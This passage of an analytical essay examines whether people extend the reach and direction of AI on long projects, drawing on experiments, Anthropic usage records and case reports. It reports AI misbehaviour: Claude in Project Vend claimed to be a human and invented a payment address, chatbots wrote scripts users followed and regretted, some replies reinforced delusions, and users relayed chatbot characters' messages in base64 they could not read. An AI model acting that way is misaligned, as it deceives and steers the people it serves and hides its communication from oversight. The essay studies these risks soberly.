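Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, studied a larger group and tested whether people remember which ideas were their own, a question closer to the direction claim. The 184 participants each came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and wrote a sentence explaining each one. They used a chatbot, GPT-4.1 mini, for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they said whether they had worked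 on it and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence each came from them alone or from work with the AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Idea | Sentence | Remembers working on it | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Person | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | With AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
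| With AI | With AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they correctly identified its origin only 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and usually claimed the idea as their own. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. When the chatbot had written the sentence for a person's own idea, the person credited the idea to the AI about a third of the time.

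Ines makes the first mistake easy to repeat by writing the model's proposals into her document in her own words. By the summer she may believe that selling electric bicycles was always her idea, and people seldom correct a plan they think was their own. She would need the old transcripts to find out which changes in her plans began with the model, because she would often misremember.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect for someone like her. When using AI, participants had to copy the chatbot's text and could edit it only by deleting, so they had little effort of their own to remember. They did not know that there would be a memory test, and the problems weren't theirs. Most people would presumably remember more about a decision involving their own savings. Zindulka and colleagues mention other limits, including the single small model, the fixed one-week delay, and the lack of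 access to chat histories, which real users can consult. However, half a year of advice leaves far more time for confusion than one week.

### Leaving the memory to software

If people are unreliable at carrying information from one session to the next, software might do it better. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people who wrote to an AI diary companion for four months. In each session, the software randomly gave the model one of seven amounts of past conversation, from a summary alone to the summary plus everything said. Users were equally satisfied with all seven. The team confirmed only 62 moments in 1,872 sessions when a user explicitly repeated something from an earlier conversation. A summary was apparently enough for this kind of talk. But every setting included a summary, so the trial doesn't show what happens when the user has to do all the remembering.

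The model also made poor use of what the software gave it. When its input contained all the past conversations, it correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about earlier facts that users had alluded to, but it mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its ordinary replies to the messages that alluded to them. When one user wrote about relaxing with music the chatbot had recommended, the reply was friendly but general, although the model could name the artists when asked. The 7.9% figure overstates the problem, because a good reply needn't mention every fact. By a more lenient measure, which counts any sign that the model remembered the topic, it succeeded in 22.2% of these moments. Even if the model had full memory, Ines might therefore have to ask whether a new workshop fits her rent limit before the limit affects the advice.

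The contents of the memory can also change the advice. In Shimgekar and colleagues' stress study, both chatbots kept summaries of earlier conversations, and one also received sleep, heart rate and activity data from a ring its users wore. Body-related exercises made up 14.5% of that chatbot's suggestions, compared with 5.7% of the other's. Users of the chatbot with ring data reported a larger fall in stress, 14.2% against 3.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also did not assign people to groups at random. Each person's group depended partly on which of two flyers they had answered, and only one mentioned a smart ring.

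Akbulut and colleagues randomly varied whether a chatbot had memory. One group's chatbot received a summary of the earlier days, a second group's received a profile from a questionnaire, and a third group's started from nothing each time. Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and their rate of disclosing personal information grew faster. These last two results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they could be due to chance.

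The design also limits what the trial can show about who should keep a project's memory. The researchers set a new topic every day, so the conversations did not depend on one another, and they asked nobody to keep notes. Participants in the laboratory trial worked on one project long enough to need a record, but the researchers varied only their access to the models. Neither trial compares notes kept by a person with notes kept by software on a task that would fail if the notes were wrong.

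## Usage records: longer tasks at work and scripts followed in private life

Trials like these reach at most a few thousand people, who agreed to take part and are often paid to come back. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations that people began for their own reasons. These records have no control group, and outsiders can rarely check them because the companies publish only totals and summaries to protect users' privacy. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published figures on the length of the tasks people complete with Claude, which bear on reach, and on people who let Claude decide what they say and do in private life, which bear on direction.

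### A time horizon from real conversations

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates a time horizon from everyday use. It is the January edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, the interface through which other programs call a model, all from one week in November 2025. Each chat record contains a whole conversation, but each API record contains only one input and its reply, because nothing in the data links one request to the next.

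Anthropic used Claude to estimate task length and success in two million records because it couldn't time people on the tasks the way METR does for its tests. For each record, it asked Claude in separate prompts how long the task would take a person without AI and whether Claude had completed it. Anthropic then grouped the records by task using O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and fitted a straight line to show how success falls as tasks get longer.

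In the API records, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks that would take a person five hours or more. The trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, compared with 2 hours on METR's benchmark for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a widely used model at the time. In the chat records, success fell much more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. At first sight, a user who can reply lets Claude handle tasks about five times as long.

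Anthropic got its figure of a 50% success rate at 19 hours by extending a line, rather than by measuring it. The average chat task would take a person about three hours. Because the line falls slowly, a small error in its slope greatly changes the task length at which it reaches 50%. Suppose the line stands at 67%, the average success rate in chat, for three-hour tasks. To reach 50% at 19 hours, it has to lose about one percentage point per hour. If it loses two points per hour, it reaches 50% at 11.5 hours, and if it loses half a point, at 37 hours. The decline may also not stay straight. Fithian's work on METR's tasks gives reason to suspect that a line fitted mainly to short tasks makes long ones look too easy.

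Even a true horizon of 19 hours would fall far short of Ines's 1,000-hour project. Claude estimated that the average chat task takes 15 minutes when the person and the model work on it together. At the same ratio of solo to joint time, 19 hours of human work would take about an hour and a half of conversation. A person can manage that without keeping notes or holding on to a goal for months. The 19-hour figure therefore reflects what a user's replies add within one conversation.

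It also depends on how well Claude judges its own work. Anthropic compared several versions of its questions with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, and a simple question about success matched the ratings better than a complicated one. In earlier work, Claude's time estimates correlated with the time people actually spent on software tasks. Anthropic is confident that the measures point in the right direction but does not treat any of them as exact. A transcript also can't show whether the work held up afterwards. If Ines thanks Claude for a budget that leaves out insurance, the conversation looks like a success.

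### Where the gap could come from

Anthropic suggests that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct the course after each one. This is plausible, and the user wouldn't need much skill, only the ability to tell a bad result from a good one and ask again. If a single attempt at a five-hour task succeeds 45% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds about 70% of the time. However, Laban and colleagues found that models did much worse when they received the facts over several turns. Their simulated users only supplied information, whereas a real user can object to a wrong answer, so both may be right.

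The users' choice of tasks could also produce the gap without any help from them. METR gives every model the same tasks, but the people in Anthropic's records chose what to bring to Claude. For example, if eight-hour tasks came in two equally common kinds, and Claude completed 60% of the routine kind and 20% of the other, a fixed test would show a 40% success rate. If users had learned to bring only the routine kind, the records would show 60%, even if nobody had corrected a reply. Users have fewer short tasks to avoid, so this selection raises success rates more for long tasks than for short ones. That flattens the line relating success to task length, so it crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

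Anthropic itself expects the selection problem in both sets of records, since companies that use the API pick tasks that are easy to automate. Chat users were more likely to bring tasks they couldn't have done alone, but a task that is hard for the user can be easy for Claude. Anthropic warns that a better model might not improve the figures, because users could respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks.

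Chat and API users also do different kinds of work. About half of the API records concern computing and mathematics, compared with 36% of the chats. In chat, Claude judged 78% of requests for help with managing everyday life and 61% of software requests successful, so a service with more everyday requests will look more reliable. An API record can also come from the middle of a longer exchange, in which case Claude rates one step without knowing whether the next one completed the task.

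API requests would take a person 1.7 hours on average and succeed 49% of the time, yet the fitted line reaches 50% only at 3.5 hours. This is probably because the line counts each kind of task once, however many requests it includes, so common tasks with low success rates have little influence. If each request counted equally, the API horizon might be well under two hours.

Claude estimated that users could have completed 82% of the software requests and 96% of the everyday ones without AI. In such cases, a person working with Claude may well do more than Claude alone, but the person could have done the same work unaided, only more slowly. The records are therefore better evidence that people save time than that they achieve something new.

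### Practice and the cost of staying involved

If users' contributions matter, those with more practice should do better. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) compared February conversations from people who had signed up at least six months earlier with those from everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again by Claude's own rating. Some of the difference arose because they brought different tasks. It was about 3 points among conversations of the same narrow type, such as valuing a particular company, and about 4 after Anthropic also controlled for the model, purpose and country.

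Anthropic thinks these users may have learned to get more out of Claude, but it compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Early customers may have been programmers or otherwise unusually skilled from the start. People who got poor results may also have left, and the records include nobody who has stopped using Claude. Longer-standing users went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less, which may also be a sign of learning. In the laboratory trial with novices, however, heavier use was not associated with success on the one task where the researchers could check. Practice may help most when the user already knows what a good answer looks like.

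AI agents still need people too. According to Help Net Security's report on OpenAI's announcement of September 2026, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a researcher four to eight hours. If that share still held in October and applied to the same tasks as OpenAI's figure of 35% success for agents working alone, people would have at least doubled the number of successes, to more than 70% of tasks. That would strongly support the reach claim, but an intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon of rewriting, and in the second case the person has done a good part of the task.

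At Anthropic, the person's time limits what a person and an AI agent can do together. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, a BusinessToday news report on the same study, says that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person's input. The landlord's reply that waited in Ines's inbox for ten days was an extreme case of the same delay.

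Checking takes time as well. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees respond by building tools that make the agents' work easier to survey and by monitoring chains of agents. The researchers call this meta-work, and BusinessToday reports that it grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The number of steps Ines and a model could complete in the earlier calculation depended heavily on the share of errors she notices. An employee who can't read all of the output has to rely on her tools to show her the errors that matter.

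Output per employee rose as people adopted the new tools, even when the researchers followed the same person over time. Anthropic sells the product and its staff know it unusually well, so the gains at other companies are probably smaller. Higher output also doesn't show that people took on longer tasks. A sales team that closes more deals with Claude may be doing many more short tasks, each of which the model could have done alone.

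### How much users leave to the model

Anthropic's later edition of the Index, which covers usage from spring 2026, uses a scale from 1 to 5 to measure how many decisions users leave to Claude, but it does not update the horizon comparison. Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because someone has to choose among many possible designs.

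For almost every type of output, people left more to Claude in Claude Code, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands, than in chat or in Cowork, a related product for office work. The average difference in score was 0.37 points. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of it to people handing over the same tasks more completely and the rest to a different mix of tasks. When the output was a blog post or an article, the median chat or Cowork conversation involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one message from a person. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model, so people choosing more capable models for Claude Code cannot fully explain it.

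This matters for the direction claim because a user can correct only what she sees in time. Over 13 rounds, a writer has a dozen chances to explain that she meant something else, whereas a writer who sends one message sees only the finished result, which may be easier to accept than to redo. In the drift calculation, a product that asks Ines fewer questions could lower the fraction she corrects in each session, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

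People seem to stay more involved when the work is worth more. Users took about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations as in conversations about those of the worst-paid group, and Claude's replies were longer too. But a turn can be a correction or just a request to go on, so the count is evidence that users participate in the work, in Drexler's terms, but not that they guide it.

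Making plans like Ines's is an ordinary use of these products. Of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy, Anthropic classed 44% as work and 49% as personal. The work plans were mostly about starting businesses or producing content. Conversations about starting a business peaked on weekends. Anthropic did not report how many of these plans anyone carried out, or whether the businesses were what their owners had wanted.

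### Messages sent as the model wrote them

Users sometimes take ready-made decisions from Claude and act on them at once, more often in private life than in technical work. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. The researchers consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these effects. They say a conversation has potential for action distortion when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

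A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar cases, and a language model summarized each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's. This is a lenient measure on a four-level scale, since it counts a severe rating as close to a moderate one. The table uses the approximate rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

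| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Judgments of value | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each type occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. For Ines, however, the rate of moderate cases for actions matters more. A severe rating requires someone to outsource many decisions in several areas of life, while a moderate one covers people who regularly hand over significant but separate decisions. Someone who lets a chatbot run a single project would probably get a moderate rating, so the relevant rate is closer to one conversation in a hundred than one in six thousand.

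About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of distortion, compared with about 1% of those about business and finance. But people talk to Claude about business and finance far more often. Based on the figures in Anthropic's summary, about one in 320 conversations was about business and finance and had this potential.

One group of conversations closely resembles the argument about an adviser and its followers. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and gave instructions on when to send them, such as waiting three or four hours. As far as the researchers could tell, users sent the messages with few or no changes. They then immediately asked what to say next. In another group, users did the same with job applications, legal documents and break-up messages, and left nearly every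 decision to Claude. In a third group, users handed over matters such as business plans, financial decisions and medical treatment, and often reported back for further instructions.

However, each exchange took place within a single conversation, so the chat program supplied the earlier messages and the users did not have to keep notes. The users started the exchanges and carried out the actions. An instruction to wait several hours suggests that some conversations lasted a day or more, which would make them a small example of people continuing a course of action that the model could not continue by itself.

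In conversations with potential for action distortion, the most common pattern was stable, meaning that users came back at each new decision but the decisions did not become more consequential. In a substantial number of other conversations, they did. Conversations that could distort beliefs mostly escalated, including some in which Claude's replies reinforced delusions. A stable pattern fits a constant tendency better than a plan that builds towards something. It also fits the simpler explanation that someone who has found a convenient way to write difficult messages keeps using it.

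### Regret, approval and the users' own goals

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, family members or former partners messages that Claude had written or helped with. Many regretted it at once and felt that the words weren't theirs, and the messages often led to conflict or rejection. The researchers illustrated this regret with phrases that a model wrote to convey the general sense, not with quotations from users.

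The true number could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as a probable lower bound because people who regret a message may not return to the chatbot to say so. But they looked for signs of regret only in conversations already rated moderate or severe, and the 270 cases are about 2% of the roughly 13,000 such conversations for actions. If the rating model wrongly detected regret in one in a hundred of these conversations, about half of the 270 cases would be errors.

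Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had rated Claude's replies with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs continued to give high ratings, presumably because they had not noticed the beliefs were false. Those who rate conversations are not typical users, and each rating applies to a whole conversation, so these data can't show whether the same people would have preferred a more cautious answer.

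This result complicates short-sighted training. Under MONA, a developer would ignore what users say later, but the regret appears later, so a developer that used only immediate ratings would reward the scripts that lead to it. Sharma and colleagues suggest exploring training on users' long-term outcomes. This would include the regret in the reward, but it would also restore the incentive to steer people towards outcomes that score well. An overseer who could predict the regret when the script is first proposed would avoid both problems, but she would have to know something about the user's values.

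Ordinary training does not seem to solve the problem by itself. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision, and generated up to 32 replies to each. They then selected the best reply with a preference model, a program that scores replies the way people are likely to and supplies part of the reward in training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The replies it selected took over the decision about as often as randomly chosen ones would. The model that graded the replies sometimes treated near-identical answers differently, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

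These users chose their own goals, such as winning back a former partner, and asked Claude for the words. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users actively sought such help and usually accepted it with little resistance, and it concludes that they gave up control voluntarily. That is a good reason not to call Claude's influence manipulation. But Claude determined the tone, the timing and the next move, and the users who regretted their messages ended up in situations they didn't want. In this respect they resemble Ines, who chose to open a shop but not to sell electric bicycles.

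The study can't show that Claude's tendencies caused this, because it covers only Claude. Comparing different companies' records would not be enough either, because different models also attract different kinds of users, as Sharma and colleagues point out. The study also doesn't compare Claude with human advisers, and a message that a friend wrote can feel wrong later too.

Sharma and colleagues extend the concern from individuals to society. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents that work alone. If the teams' work consistently expressed values that people working without AI would not express, and the teams still won because they were more efficient, more and more important work would move away from human values. This could happen without any AI system having a long time horizon. But the argument requires the departures to be in the same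 direction. If one user's scripts are too aggressive and another's too timid, they may partly cancel out, as the random shifts did in the drift calculation. The study found potential for distortion in many directions and did not test whether Claude pushes large numbers of people the same way.

### Returning to the same project

Sharma and colleagues could see a user return for the next instruction only if she did so in the same conversation. If Ines opened a new chat every Monday, her chats would appear as 26 unrelated conversations, and probably no more than one would fall in the week they studied. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it often takes several conversations to tell whether someone acted on advice. Anthropic says that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

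There is some indirect evidence that users continue across sessions. In one group of conversations with strong emotional attachment, users did what Ines does with her document, carefully keeping files and written instructions that restored the same AI partner whenever a new session began. This shows that such users exist, but not how often people do the same for a project. The March figures on experienced users show that some people still use Claude six months or a year after signing up, but they don't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe every week from someone who is building a business.

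The work data and the private-life data can't fill this gap for each other, because each leaves out what the other measures. The work records show whether a task succeeded but not whether the result was what the user wanted in the long run. The study of private life examines whose values a decision expressed, but it doesn't follow projects to completion, and it excludes technical conversations, where long tasks are common. If Ines finished a business plan built around a loan she would later regret, the January method would count a success. The December method might count a moderate case of handing over decisions, and the two results would not be linked.

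Anthropic can connect a person's separate sessions. For a survey it began in April 2026, it used privacy-preserving methods to link the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's sessions between mid-May and early June, and then compared their expectations about AI with the way they worked with Claude. With the same link, a classifier could estimate how many of a person's sessions continued an earlier project, whether the stated goal had changed since the previous session, and whether the change first appeared in the user's message or in Claude's reply. A few weeks would be too short to follow a project such as a shop, and the survey reached mainly frequent users, who are more likely to return. Even so, the analysis would give the first estimate of how many people are in Ines's position, and Anthropic could ask them in a follow-up survey whether they still wanted what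 they had set out to do.

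## Case reports: people who kept a project, a shop or a chatbot character going

Anthropic's records seldom show what became of a project after the conversation ended. Case reports can, because somebody followed one project and wrote down who kept the notes, restarted the software and noticed the mistakes. One reliable report is enough to show that an arrangement is possible, but not how common it is, since people mostly write up what surprised them. It also can't show what would have happened without the person's help, since nobody reran the project without it.

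Four kinds of case resemble Ines's situation or reverse it. Claude solved a mathematics problem while its user watched over its notes. Claude also ran a small office shop while people did the physical work. Startups hired people for errands their software couldn't do. Reddit users saved and shared the text that brings a chatbot character back in a new session. The table shows who supplied each of the five functions.

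| Case | Who stores the state | Who starts the next step | Who acts | Who catches errors | Who holds the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | Claude, in a file, after repeated reminders | Software; the user after breakdowns | Claude, by running programs | Claude's test programs, then two people | The user |
| Office shop | Claude, in notes | Software and customers' messages | People do the physical work; Claude orders and sets prices | Staff, later also a second AI agent | Anthropic, through its instructions |
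| Hired errands | Software | Software | People, one errand at a time | The hired person or the customer | The customer |
| Chatbot character | Users, later also ChatGPT's memory | Users | Users | Outsiders, or a different model | Disputed |

### A mathematics problem

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had worked on for several weeks. The problem came up while he was writing a new volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a cube of m × m × m points, each with three coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave every point, and each raises one coordinate by 1, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to find a rule that, for any m above 2, divides all the arrows into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved it for m = 3, and his friend Filip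 Stappers had found solutions for every m from 4 to 16, but no general rule.

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's wording and told it to update a file called plan.md after every program it ran, before doing anything else. Claude wrote and ran one search program after another. About an hour into the session, the 31st attempt produced a rule that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

An earlier attempt helped Claude find the general rule. In attempt 20 it had found a solution by random search, but only for a small cube. Several dead ends followed, including a near miss at attempt 27 that attempt 29 showed to be hopeless. In attempt 30 Claude went back to the solution from attempt 20 and found that, within each layer of the cube, the choice of arrow depended on only one coordinate, which led to the general rule. Knuth doesn't say whether Claude got the old solution from the file or still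 had it in its context window.

Stappers had to restart Claude more than once when it stopped on random errors, and some search results were lost each time. He also had to remind it after every two or three programs to write down its progress, although he had originally told it to do so without exception. He did not choose the methods or the order in which Claude tried them. After Claude found a rule, he tested it for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it holds for all odd m. Knuth also worked out that 760 rules of the same simple type exist.

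Claude did worse on even values of m. When Stappers asked it to continue with them, it seemed to get stuck, and eventually it could no longer write and run its own programs correctly, so he stopped it. Sinha and colleagues found a similar decline over long sessions in their experiments, but one session isn't enough to establish the cause here.

Other models soon settled the even case, again with people as intermediaries. Stappers tried Claude again for about four hours, and progress sped up once he suggested a particular optimisation package. Ho Boon Suan, in Singapore, got a program for even m from GPT-5.3 Codex. He later asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the program always works, and it produced a 14-page proof that he did not have to edit. Maximilian Reitbauer found a simpler rule for odd m and reached his proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He was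 the only connection between the two models, so his role is the closest of these to the one Ines plays.

In METR's terms this was a task of at least several weeks, since Knuth had worked on it that long without success, and Claude with Stappers finished half of it in an hour. This supports the reach claim less strongly than it seems to, because a program can check a proposed rule in seconds. Claude could therefore try many ideas and discard the bad ones, which no one can do with locations for a bicycle shop. It is also unclear how much Stappers contributed, since Claude might have succeeded without the reminders or failed without the restarts. The successful session was short enough that anyone could test this by running it twenty times with a person's help and twenty times without.

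The case has no bearing on the direction claim. The goal was a few fixed sentences, and any valid rule would have satisfied Knuth.

### A shop in an office

A shop is a better test of direction because its owner has to make many decisions that have no provably correct answer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, while people did the physical work.

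In *Project Vend*, a blog post about the experiment, Willison lists some of the tools Claude had, including a place to keep notes, web search, and a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, where customers could write to it. Unlike Ines's chatbot, Claude therefore stored its own state and did not depend on one user to come back and start it.

The shop kept going but lost money. Anthropic recounts that employees goaded Claude into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claude also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* adds that Claude invented a Venmo payment address and gave all its customers steep discounts.

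These failures had different causes. The invented payment address was an error of execution, and a customer who tried to pay would soon have noticed it. Selling the cubes at a loss was mainly bad judgement, because Claude quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The discounts look more like a failure of memory. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claude announced it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

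Better notes might have prevented this relapse, but if it came from a strong tendency to please whoever is writing, it would have happened even with perfect notes. In terms of the drift calculation, the lean towards generosity returned in every conversation, and the people in those conversations had no reason to correct it because they wanted cheap tungsten. Ines, by contrast, wants her shop to survive. A person in the loop helps only if that person has an interest in the project's success.

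In the experiment's second phase, newer versions of Claude took over the shop, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Anthropic gave them a customer database, a better web browser and a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash that set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that the shop then became profitable and that weeks with negative margins largely stopped. The database should help with memory, the browser with execution and the manager with judgement, while a stronger model could improve all three. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the profit doesn't show which of these abilities the first shopkeeper lacked.

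Seymour Cash, the AI manager, was an attempt to have software catch the errors. But a manager built on a similar model is likely to share the shopkeeper's tendencies, which makes it a weaker check than a human accountant. The Decoder's article also describes the two agents debating eternal transcendence, which suggests that they did not always keep each other focused on the business.

Andon Labs has since moved on to a café. The Executive Brief reports claims that AI agents there hire staff, manage supplies and pass labour inspections with no human making decisions. An outsider could judge these claims only with a log of every time a person stepped in and what would have gone wrong otherwise. With the same log for the office shop, an outsider could also tell how much of its second-phase profit came from the people around it.

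### Software that hires people

Claude needed people to fill its refrigerator, and several companies now sell this kind of help to AI agents or their users. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets an agent search for a person by price or skill and book them for a task. bzh.life's *З'явився сайт, на якому ШІ може наймати людей для виконання завдань*, a Ukrainian news report, says that more than 130 people signed up on the first night, including founders of AI startups. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*, citing WIRED, later reported over 11,000 job advertisements, including $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour for playing exhibition badminton.

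Much of this looks like publicity. One early job was to carry a sign through a crowded place saying that an AI had paid the bearer to hold it, which advertises the website no matter who thought of it. A job advertisement also doesn't mean the job was done, and an agent may post one because its owner wants to see what happens. The most convincing example of real demand in Semafor's report is an agent helping to run a convention, which noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more, something the convention needed whether or not the website existed. A better measure than the number of job advertisements would be the number of completed jobs that agents paid for without their owners telling them to try the site, and how many of those agents hired someone again.

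Demand is clearer for personal assistants, because customers pay to have their own errands done. Duckbill launched in 2023 at $99 a month, with 30 full-time employees who booked dentists, bought football boots and sorted out medical bills, according to The Boston Globe's *This Boston startup wants to tackle your to-do list* (2023). Fast Company's *Duckbill blends AI and human intelligence for personal assistant service* reports that its chief executive, Meghan Joyce, said at the time that customers always dealt with a person, while language models helped in the background. By autumn 2026, Duckbill was also letting other companies' software pass tasks to its workers. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNBC report, explains that the tasks are broken into smaller pieces that a person can do reliably.

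The same report covers two other assistants. Wajo uses people to make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated programs out. Solving one takes a person little skill, but it gets the software past a barrier meant to stop it. Dazzle, a startup run by former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer, hires people to check its recommendations and take over when the software is unsure. IBTimes UK's *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Used AI to Describe Her Daughter* also reports that, according to Mayer, people help with complicated requests.

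One of Dazzle's customers wanted a new roof, a window repair and a glass top for a table. The software confused the two kinds of glass and began checking whether the tabletop would fit the window, until a human worker noticed and took over. Nobody noticed in time when a customer asked Faff, an assistant that works through WhatsApp, to book a courier. According to Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*, Faff made bookings on three platforms, the courier complained that the AI was phoning him every minute, and the customer had to sort it out himself.

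These services reverse Ines's arrangement. She follows the whole project for months while the model receives one session at a time. Here, the software keeps track of the project and each hired worker sees a single errand. Like the programmers in Ought's relays, the worker knows only what the instructions say. Someone hired to count pigeons can refuse an openly criminal job but can't tell whether an innocent one belongs to a bad plan. Ines could tell, at least in principle, because she handles the lease, the loan and the electric bicycles. When software hires the workers, only the customer is in a position to notice that a project has gone wrong, and the customer may see nothing until the end.

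The reversal also demands more of the software. Ines's chatbot needs to propose a sensible next step when she asks, while an agent that hires people has to know what it has already done, decide when to act, describe each errand to a stranger and judge the result. The errands were easy, and the mistakes with the glass and the courier both happened in coordinating them. Companies that sell human help have an interest in saying that AI can't manage alone, so their explanations deserve some caution, but the two incidents support them.

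Semafor connects RentAHuman with an old warning from AI safety activists that a system without a body could be dangerous by paying people to act for it. RentAHuman shows that hiring people is easy, but not that an agent could run a long and harmful plan this way. Each additional worker might become suspicious and report the plan.

### Chatbot characters that users restore

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes cases from Reddit in which people believed they had awakened a conscious character in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Adele Lopez read hundreds of these accounts, perhaps thousands. No customer or company set the goal in these cases. The characters had much in common, above all a mystical preoccupation with spirals. Like everything else in a session, such a character is lost when the session ends. Some of these users also had psychotic episodes, which Lopez treats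 as a related but separate problem.

Users restored the characters with text. Lopez uses "seed" for a short prompt that brings out this type of character in a new chat, and "spore" for a larger collection of information about one particular character, with which a user can revive it in a later session or move it to another company's model. Users shared spore-making guides that people without technical training could follow. They also posted their characters' messages on Reddit, where other users copied them into their own chats and posted the replies, so that two characters appeared to converse. Lopez reports in a follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, that one user joked about people "being used as copy and paste bots". In one such exchange, the messages switched to base64, an encoding that most people can't read. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. If so,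 they supplied the memory and the connection but could not have caught any error.

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to draw on past chats, which automated some of the storing. Users said this helped, but the wave of cases had begun at the start of the month, so Lopez thinks a model update on 27 March is a likelier trigger. On her account, the characters' persistence depended on a model that readily produced them and people willing to bring them back. Automatic memory helped but wasn't necessary.

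The success of seeds fits the idea that a stable tendency can replace a stored plan. A short prompt can hold very little of a character's history, so most of what reappears must come from the model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, she judged from her own impression that they produced a character of the expected type about half the time.

In her follow-up of March 2026, Lopez estimates that the characters directed a project in about 30% of cases. Users spread seeds, founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights, and most of them had not seemed likely to start anything like this. Of the four kinds of case, this is the strongest evidence for the direction claim. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in August 2025 came close to a test of the claim, because the users stayed the same while their model changed. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have since stopped posting about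 spirals. But OpenAI brought the model back within days, many people lose interest in a hobby over seven months, and Lopez had no comparison group. The other half carried on, which their saved text would have let them do with other models.

Others can check part of this account by reading the public posts and trying the seeds on current models. But Lopez chose the cases by hand and found only a few full transcripts, so it is usually unclear whether the user or the model first proposed a project. She also estimates that models wrote most of the posts, so even a user's description of what happened may be chatbot text. She could not tell from her search how many people tried a seed and soon gave up.

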